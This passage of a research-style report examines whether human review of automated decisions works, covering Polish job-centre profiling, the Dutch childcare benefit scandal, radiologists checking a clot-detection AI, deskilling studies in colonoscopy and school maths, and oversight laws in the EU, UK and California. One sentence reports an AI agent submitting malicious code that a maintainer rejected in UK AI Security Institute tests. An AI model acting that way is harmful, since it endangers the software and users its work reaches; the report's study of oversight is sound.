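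A simpler explanation is that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, as HIIG reports. Heavy workloads and discouragement from managers, which EDPS describes, also made it harder for clerks to disagree. The override rate could also miss some disagreement. If a clerk foresaw a bad result and chose a different answer during the interview, the computer would produce the profile the clerk wanted, and no override would be recorded.

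The people affected could do little to correct mistakes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling excluded many unemployed people from help and deprived them of a right of appeal, although AlgorithmWatch reports that many complained under administrative law. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court, arguing mainly that parliament should have decided what data it could use. The government later scrapped the system.

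### A risk score without reasons

Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for manual review. Data analysts and enforcement staff chose the model's indicators from past experience, and the model gave each a weight. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) condemns this as racial profiling.

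A civil servant had to review each flagged application but received no explanation for its high score, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The reviewer could therefore check the application but not the reasons for suspecting it, and couldn't object when a family's citizenship had raised its score.

More time might not have helped. A caseworker who knows only that a file is "high risk" may keep looking until something turns up, such as a missing signature. Under the authority's harsh rules, a family could then have to repay a large sum immediately. The flag would then go on record as correct, and an auditor who applied the same rules would agree. The auditor would discover the injustice only by asking whether a missing signature should count as fraud.

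The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

Amnesty International says the model also learned from experience, which can make a group look riskier because it is checked more often. Suppose that 10% of applications from each of two groups contain an error, but caseworkers check 40 of every 100 applications from one group and 10 of every 100 from the other. On average, they find four errors in the first group and one in the second. A model trained on errors found per applicant would score the first group as four times as risky, and the office would check even more of its applications.

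The tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Some lost their homes, and the scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, according to the tax publisher Nextens. Amnesty International blames harsh recovery policies and rigid interpretations of the law as well as the model. The scandal is therefore good evidence that a manual review can fail to protect people, but it reveals little about how closely caseworkers read the files.

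### Radiologists who were usually right to disagree

Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, uses an AI tool made by Aidoc to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The tool flags suspected clots, and a radiologist interprets the scan. A study in the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* compared the tool's conclusions with the radiologists' on 32,501 scans. They agreed on 97.8%, according to *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026). Chest specialists then reviewed every disagreement and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of cases.

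Carey (2024), in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, reports that Northwell routinely ran the tool on these scans between September 2021 and February 2023, so the researchers don't seem to have chosen unusually difficult or easy ones. They took each radiologist's yes-or-no answer from a required field in the report, compared it with the result of software that read the text, and checked any mismatch by hand.

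The radiologists' main contribution was finding clots that the tool had missed. These made up 483, or 15%, of the confirmed cases, according to the respiratory care magazine RT. A reviewer who accepted the tool's negative results would have missed all of them. The radiologists had several advantages over the other reviewers. They could see the whole scan, they had the training to interpret it, and their report was the diagnosis. They also had to write a report whether or not they agreed with the tool, so disagreeing probably took little extra work.

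A radiologist may have reached a conclusion before looking at the tool's output, so the 2% of disagreements aren't necessarily overrides in the usual sense. The 97.8% agreement isn't evidence that radiologists deferred to the tool, since two competent readers working separately would also agree on most scans.

The specialists reviewed only disagreements, so they could not find clots that both the radiologist and the tool had missed. The study reports that radiologists informed by AI found 99.2% of clots, but this figure apparently leaves out shared misses. If both had missed a clot in 0.5% of the roughly 29,000 scans they agreed were negative, the radiologists' true detection rate would be about 95%.

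The results also changed before publication. When the researchers presented the same number of scans at a conference in 2024, Carey reported that radiologists had been right in only 77% of 708 disagreements. The largest change was in cases where the tool flagged a clot and the radiologist rejected it. The tool was right in 37% of these cases in the conference results, compared with 14.4% in the published study. These percentages imply that the number of real clots radiologists had rejected fell from about 94 to about 25. Neither Iversen nor RT explains the revision. Both versions support the claim that radiologists were usually right to disagree, but they differ greatly on how many patients would have been better off if the radiologist had accepted the tool's result.

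A similar disagreement rate can accompany the opposite result. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared radiologists' original reports with an AI's output for 3,316 patients. The reports and the AI disagreed on 95 patients, or 2.9%. The reports missed 60 clots and contained nine false alarms, while the AI missed 23 clots and raised two false alarms. If almost all of these errors were among the disagreements, the AI was right in about seven out of ten disagreements. A manager couldn't tell from a disagreement rate of 2% to 3% alone whether a hospital should rely more on its radiologists or its AI.

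Careful review can also stop an AI agent. In July 2026, for example, an open-source maintainer reportedly rejected malicious code from an agent during tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

### When reviewers start to agree more

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows another hospital system for several years after it introduced a similar tool. In the first year, when the AI flagged a scan as showing a clot, radiologists rejected the finding 30% of the time. By the second year this had fallen to 12%, and the rate then stayed roughly stable. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have learned that the tool was reliable, or may have begun to defer to it too much. They also suggest that the institution may have encouraged agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and legal liability.

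Follow-up scans do little to separate these explanations. Some patients whose radiologist had rejected the AI's flag were scanned again within 30 days. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 65.4% of cases and that there was one in 30.8%, apparently just 17 and eight of 26 patients. A clot could also form or disappear between scans. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one on the second only 36.1% of the time.

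The review times are also hard to interpret. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at roughly 3.6 hours while the number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled. But most of that time may have been waiting, so the figure can't show whether radiologists spent less time looking at each scan.

Individual override rates may mislead managers even more. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none of the AI's positive flags. But during the AI period, the median radiologist read only about five scans a month, and the AI flagged about one in nine, or about seven a year. A radiologist who rejects 12% of flags on average would, by chance, reject none in about four years out of ten.

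The hospital's software also recorded how often radiologists moved their cursor over the image of a suspected clot. Those who did so for about 8% of alerts agreed with the AI's positive findings 81% of the time, as did those who did so for about 45%. Agreement was 91% among those who did so for about 26%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists bypassed the tool and relied on their own judgement, while the most engaged examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. Cursor movement is a crude measure of attention, but the result illustrates how different habits can produce the same override rate.

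### Telling inattention from other causes

| Case | Who set the criterion | What the reviewer could see | What disagreement cost | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Managers, in a list | No patient file, according to former staff | Time, with a monthly count of cases | Too little time and information, by design |
| Polish job centres | The ministry, in software | The person and their answers | A conflict with restrictive rules and sometimes with managers | Too little authority |
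| Dutch childcare benefits | Data analysts and enforcement staff | The application, but no reasons for the score | No money recovered | Too little information, and pressure to recover money |
| Northwell Health | Doctors, who want to find clots | The whole scan | Probably little, since they had to write a report anyway | Review usually worked |

None of the three failures is good evidence of inattention. Even an attentive Cigna doctor couldn't read a file in 1.2 seconds, and even an attentive Dutch caseworker wouldn't know why a family had a high score. Cigna's records show the lack of time because the average review was far shorter than any reading of a file would take. The screen's design shows the lack of information, and the rules and staff complaints show the lack of authority. An override rate alone can't show any of these causes.

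Inattention is harder to find in such records because it means reviewers failed to use the time, information and authority they had. Researchers can look for signs of it, such as fewer overrides when reviewers are likely to be tired. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists rejected 18.5% of positive flags during the day and 15.4% at night, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Even a clear difference might have been due to differences between patients, since more of the night scans came from the emergency department.

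An institution could separate the causes by having staff review a random sample of past cases again under different conditions. It could give some reviewers more time, show others the system's reasons, and let a third group give private verdicts that their managers would never see. If the private verdicts differed from the official ones much more often than ordinary second reviews did, staff were probably approving outputs they disagreed with. If none of these changes made much difference, and reviewers still missed planted errors that they could recognise once someone pointed them out, the most likely explanation would be inattention.

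## Surveys and long-term studies of whether people lose the skill to judge

An inattentive reviewer could recognise an error by looking at it properly. Other reviewers read the file carefully and still approve a bad output because they have forgotten, or never learned, what a good one looks like, so more time won't help them. An employer can tell which problem a reviewer has by saying that a file contains an error and letting them search for as long as they like. A reviewer who was only inattentive should usually find it.

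During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of patients during their first three procedures of the day but in 39.9% during later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. Doctors don't lose a skill during the day and regain it overnight, so they were probably paying less attention to the alerts in later procedures.

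### How missing skill affects a review

In the earlier model of checking, attention determines whether the reviewer checks, and skill determines d, the chance that a check finds an existing error. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.4, while a check still costs the reviewer $2 and a missed error still costs them $500, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile rises from 0.5% to 1%. At an error rate of 0.8%, the skilled reviewer checks and lets through 1.6 errors per thousand files. The less skilled reviewer has no reason to check and lets through all eight, so an office could mistake a loss of skill for laziness.

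A loss of skill also makes rejections less informative. In the earlier example, the reviewer was eight times as likely to reject a bad output as a good one, even when inattentive. If that reviewer loses skill and, at full attention, rejects only 40% of bad outputs but still 10% of good ones, the ratio falls to four. Recording how long reviews take won't reveal the problem, since a reviewer who lacks the skill to judge an output may still spend a long time on it.

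People can lose a skill or never acquire it, and Bainbridge warned of both. To detect a loss, researchers compare people's unaided work with their own earlier unaided work. Trainees who have always had AI have no such earlier work, so researchers have to compare them with trainees who learned without it.

### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of a loss of skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), a study of four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. They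 left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the tool arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience, so the fall can't be due to their never having learned the skill.

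A change in patients might explain the decline in adenoma detection. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but 14.8% of younger ones. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and age, but they adjusted for age only by splitting patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over, which is coarse. They also didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

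Workload also changed. The number of colonoscopies in the data, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar period. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have been more rushed, although they had also stopped doing screening examinations. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped show whether they were rushing.

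The examinations with AI don't settle the matter. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, also below the earlier 28.4%, though chance could explain that difference. The rates with and without AI would both fall if the later patients had fewer adenomas, but they could also both fall if doctors had begun to search less carefully whether the tool was on or off.

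The five women among the doctors account for about two-thirds of the drop in adenoma cases found. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be chance. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. But rates fell at all four centres.

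Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, which sounds more like a change in attention than a loss of skill. Doctors with decades of practice seem more likely to change their habits in three months than to lose the ability to recognize an adenoma. In a later reply to letters about the study, the researchers described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

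A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori (who also worked on the Polish study) and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Over 5,013 colonoscopies, they counted how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require laboratory tests. Six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

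For these six doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after they had used AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69, so the Norwegian result is evidence against a lasting loss of that size, though it doesn't rule out a smaller one. But AI hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

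The seven less experienced doctors did benefit from AI, with their rate rising from 31.9% before it to 39.5% with it. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was no better than before AI once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors. AI apparently had no lasting effect on their skill, good or bad. This part of the trial is weaker, because three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. That phase also came about 17 months after the first on average, and doctors at this stage would normally improve in that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

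Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A decline might therefore occur while people use AI and disappear after they stop.

Evidence from Japan makes that explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, so its doctors also worked both with and without it. Their unaided detection rate did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients beforehand got better at unaided work, while the others showed no significant change. But the study covered a single centre and excluded examinations by novices, and three years of ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. An otherwise enthusiastic editorial,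 *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the research team included developers of the AI system.

| Study | Doctors | When they worked without AI | Unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19, all experienced | On some days, while using AI on others | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After giving up AI | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
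| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | After giving up AI | 31.9% before, 36.3% after, with no difference after adjustment |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) | In some rooms, while using AI in others | No decline over three years |

Doctors' detection rate can stay steady while what they find changes. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that the Japanese figures for invasive cancer were 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it. They suggested that AI might distract doctors from serious growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that these figures represented only 31 and 16 cancers, and that unmeasured differences between the patients were a likelier cause.

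The percentages may also exaggerate the difference. Each group had 2,356 patients, so 31 cancers would be 1.3% of patients, not the published 1.8%. If the published percentages are shares of all growths found, the extra small growths found with AI would lower the cancer share even if doctors missed no cancers. The counts still differ by almost two to one, which deserves a larger study, but if the tool distracted doctors, that would not show they had lost skill.

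For now, the clinical evidence of lost skill is thin. *Augmentation or erosion* searched for direct evidence and found only the Polish study.

### People who never learn the skill

There is better evidence that AI can stop people from learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran in about fifty classes in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics.

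One group of students practised with only textbooks and notes. A second group could use GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which included material from teachers and gave hints instead of the answer, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that GPT Base raised students' scores by 48% during practice and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had a chatbot. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used the chatbot as a crutch. The harm largely disappeared with GPT Tutor, but its large advantage during practice did not produce a matching advantage afterwards.

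People's results with AI are therefore a poor guide to what they can do alone, even for experienced staff. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received an AI tool and fell slightly at the others. This is good news for patients, but the figures don't measure whether doctors' own skills changed. An editorial published with the study warned that the tool might hide a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee had to work without it.

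The school experiment tested whether students could solve problems, which is slightly different from oversight, where a reviewer has to notice that somebody else's solution is wrong. It was also short, and teenagers revising mathematics may be keener to avoid effort than professionals learning a job. The Japanese team's reply cites a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues, in which AI during initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. These trainees may have differed from others in ways unrelated to AI, but the study is a reason not to assume that every AI tool prevents learning. A trainee still has to examine a polyp after the AI draws a box around it, whereas a student can copy a finished answer to a mathematics problem without thinking.

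Experienced people can also be novices at part of their work. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a skilled software developer who uses an AI agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. The developer's general experience may make their approval look more reliable than it is.

### What people report about their own thinking

Employers can't easily take AI away from office workers to test their skills, so some researchers survey them instead. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people. Those with more confidence in the AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. Respondents also said their thinking had shifted towards verifying information, fitting the AI's answers into their work and overseeing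 the task as a whole.

This association doesn't show that AI weakened anyone's judgement. A person who asks AI to reformat a list may be rightly confident in it and put little thought into the result, and many such cases would produce the same pattern. The survey also asked about effort at only one point in time, so it can't show whether anyone's ability changed. People may also misjudge their own ability, as the misplaced confidence of Shaw and Nave's participants suggests.

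The reported shift from producing work towards checking it still matters for oversight, because checking work takes skill that people may have acquired by producing it.

Researchers at MIT looked for a more direct measure by using EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, while people wrote essays. Those who used a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as initial evidence of a cognitive drawback. Critics have objected to the small sample. The study had 54 participants, and only 18 returned for the final session, in which people who had used the model wrote without it. One would also expect less brain activity while a machine does part of the writing, so this result doesn't by itself show that the writers lost any ability.

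### Skills that can lapse and skills an overseer needs

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some losses of skill are harmless because people adapt to a reliable tool by moving their effort elsewhere. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps might take more care to expose the whole bowel wall or to decide what to do about a growth. In their view, this shift becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need if the tool is missing, working badly or misleading. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately.

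Some people compare AI with calculators, which have made some skills unnecessary but not others. Few people need to do long division by hand, but someone who types 4,800 instead of 480 still needs enough sense of scale to notice that the answer is ten times too large. People can probably lose a skill safely if they don't need it to notice the tool's mistakes, and if they could wait for a broken tool to be repaired without serious harm.

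The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* sets a stricter standard, which is that the overseer could still do the job without AI. It suggests that in many cases the overseer already couldn't, but it doesn't measure how often. The standard is also too strict for some tasks, since people can often check work they couldn't produce. A manager who can't write software can still see that a program has sent an invoice to the wrong customer.

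The stricter standard makes more sense when the mistake is an omission. The same article describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and may get worse at noticing what a contract has left out. To catch an omission, the lawyer has to know which clause should have been there, because every clause on the page could be correct.

An overseer also needs to know where the tool is weak. In the US veterans' study, AI was not associated with better detection of sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to bowel cancer. Doctors still have to find these largely by themselves, so they need to keep searching carefully even when the tool is good at finding adenomas. Software developers face a similar problem when they assume that code is correct because it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues describe this shortcut among experienced users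 of coding agents. It is reasonable only if the developer can still tell when the tests don't cover something important.

If stopping or waiting would be dangerous, someone must also be able to take over from the AI. A housing office can usually delay a placement for a day while it repairs its software, so its staff don't need to know how to calculate the scores by hand. A doctor in the middle of a colonoscopy has to keep looking for polyps unaided if the software stops marking them.

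Finally, an overseer must be able to judge whether the system is pursuing the right aim. The studies of colonoscopy and school mathematics did not test this ability, because everyone already agreed that doctors should find adenomas and students should get the right answer. A housing official who has only seen applicants ranked by a tool that predicts four events may never think to ask about a fifth, such as the risk of violence at home, even if the tool predicts those four accurately.

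## Laws that require human review, and studies of whether they can work

An employer may not pay for training, rest and second reviewers if the law only requires a person to sign each decision. The main laws on human review require more than a signature, but their requirements differ.

To see the differences, suppose a company receives 10,000 applications a year for office jobs. Its software scores each one and recommends rejecting 8,000, and a recruiter confirms every rejection with a click.

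### When a score already counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

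If a single click were enough to take a decision outside Article 22, a company could easily avoid the rule. The EU Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in outline and argued that the lender had made the decision.

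The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The judges were concerned that people would lose protection if only the lender's step counted as a decision, because a lender can't explain a score that somebody else calculated.

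Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. If the same reasoning applies to hiring, 8,000 clicks would not protect a company whose recruiters simply followed the score.

But frequent agreement with the score doesn't prove that recruiters drew on it, any more than it did for Northwell's radiologists. A recruiter who would have rejected the same applicants without seeing a score doesn't draw on it. To apply the *SCHUFA* test properly, a court needs evidence of what recruiters would have decided without the score.

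EDPS proposes that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decisions are automated and oversee them accordingly. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to estimate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool's estimates.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

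Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems (providers) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems (deployers) to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

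Article 14 also says overseers must be able to "remain aware" that they may be prone to automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other psychological bias.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

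In what the EDPS calls parallel review, neither reviewer knows what the other has decided. The word "separately" fits this better than sequential review, in which one reviewer checks the other's decision.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

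The duties may not apply at all to some systems in the listed areas, because providers can decide for themselves that a system poses no significant risk. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the criteria leave out automation bias, even though a system meant only to support a decision can end up determining it. This exception probably wouldn't cover the hiring software, because the Act always treats listed systems that profile people as high-risk.

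### Why awareness is hard to enforce

Article 14 mentions automation bias only as a matter for the provider. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the employer controls the recruiter's workload, training and hours, which also affect how closely the recruiter checks the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier think Articles 14 and 26 can plausibly be read together to require employers to address the bias as far as they can, though the text doesn't say so explicitly.

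They also warn that providers may treat a notice as enough to meet the duty. The hiring software's provider could add the message "Users may rely too much on this score" and change nothing else. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions don't prevent automation bias, which suggests that such a notice would achieve little.

Proving a breach would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier would accept biased decisions as evidence of a breach, since the Act requires oversight to be effective. But a single decision rarely reveals bias. A recruiter who wrongly rejected an applicant on the software's advice might have made the same mistake without it. Restaging the decisions as an experiment would probably cost too much, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could look for signs of inattention in the timing of reviewers' decisions.

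An expert may also have no agreed answer to compare those decisions with. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test. The overseer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind anyone to the provider's threshold. It is therefore hard to tell whether a recruiter who accepts the selection has made an error, and whether automation bias caused it.

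Because the Act names only automation bias, a provider could try to comply by making people more suspicious of every output. Laux and Ruschemeier note that people might then reject too many correct outputs, harming the employer and those affected.

They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on automation bias. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement might be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators would demand it for every high-risk system. Their argument shows that awareness is a poor target for regulation, but much of the difficulty comes from trying to prove bias in one person's decision. A regulator could more easily measure how often a whole office misses known errors.

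### Meaningful involvement in the UK, corroboration in California

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated unless a person plays a meaningful part in it. The main provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. This makes it harder for a company to rely on someone who approves decisions without considering them, but the Act also reduces the consequences when a decision counts as solely automated.

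UK law used to prohibit most solely automated decisions with significant effects. According to Mondaq's *UK Data Protection And Privacy Reform Goes Live* (2026), it now permits them unless they involve special categories of data, such as health data. The organisation must tell people about significant decisions, let them challenge those decisions, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. The company could therefore stop asking its recruiter to confirm rejections if it offered applicants these safeguards.

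The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026), the ICO planned to finalise the guidance that summer, and a statutory code is not expected to take effect until 2027. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

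Employers often don't meet that standard. The ICO spoke to more than 30 of them about recruitment and found that they often relied solely on automated tools without effective human oversight, according to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026).

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, applies to discipline and firing, but not hiring, from 1 July 2027. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the system's output if that person can't corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

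The law allows the reviewer to corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a faulty door scanner makes an employee appear to have missed 12 shifts. A reviewer who checks the scanner's records will find the same 12 missed shifts and confirm the mistake. The reviewer may also use other evidence, such as interviews and personnel files, but doesn't have to. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) adds that the law never defines "primarily relies", so employers may argue that a score was only one of several factors.

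The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes two hours of a manager's time at $50 an hour, it costs $100, so the penalty alone makes it worthwhile only when the chance of being caught is above 20%. A court can add punitive damages and legal fees, which make skipping the review riskier. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the law requires the employer to demonstrate that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

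Employees who lose their jobs this way must receive written notice and can ask for a description of the data about them. Earlier versions of the bill, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, would have entitled workers to a copy of the last 12 months of their data and let them sue for damages themselves. Legislators removed both provisions.

| Law | Main requirement | Status in October 2026 | Application to the hiring system |
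|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decisions with significant effects, subject to exceptions | Applies now | Probably, if recruiters draw strongly on the score |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Effective oversight by competent people who can override the system | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | From December 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Information, challenge and human intervention when no person is meaningfully involved | Main provisions in force since February 2026 | Yes, if the recruiter's click is not meaningful |
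| California SB 947 | Human corroboration when an employer relies primarily on a system to discipline or fire someone | Signed, applies from July 2027 | No |

### Whether people can do what the laws ask

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some emphasised that officials should keep their discretion, and others required meaningful human input. Green compared what people were supposed to do under these policies with empirical research on how people actually use algorithms.

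Green concluded that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make the problem worse by giving agencies and the public a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will check it, then blame that person when the check fails.

He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. If the hiring company were a public agency, it would have to show that its recruiters catch the software's mistakes before it could cite the recruiters as a safeguard.

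Green's conclusion goes too far if it means that no reviewer can oversee an AI system effectively, since Northwell's radiologists usually corrected their tool when they disagreed with it. His proposal doesn't depend on that conclusion, because it requires evidence about each arrangement, and an agency with reviewers like Northwell's could provide it. A weakness of the proposal is that an agency could test its reviewers during a quiet week, using volunteers who know they are being watched. It would have to repeat the test during ordinary work, especially after people had come to trust the system.

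EDPS reached similar doubts by a different route. Its 2025 report, which offers no legal interpretation, lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight.

| Subject | Mistaken assumptions |
|---|---|
| The technology | It will operate only in the conditions its designers planned for; it will hand unusual cases to a person |
| How people and systems interact | Automation doesn't influence human judgement; a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it; supervisors have the authority to decide; people and machines work better together; supervisors have the means to override; explanations improve oversight; oversight makes up for a system's faults |
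| The people | They know what to do; they are able to do it; their intentions fit the role |

The assumption about intentions is easy to overlook. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because internal targets rewarded volume.

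EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A recruiter might therefore read every application carefully and still approve an unfair rejection because it seems to suit the employer.

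EDPS supports most of its list of assumptions with individual failures. These show that an assumption can be false, but not how often it is. Some cases are also open to dispute. In 2020, an algorithm gave about 40% of British students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and an outside advisory group had no power to change it. The group's lack of authority is a clear fault, but the lower grades don't by themselves show the algorithm was wrong, because teachers can be too generous.

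### The moral crumple zone

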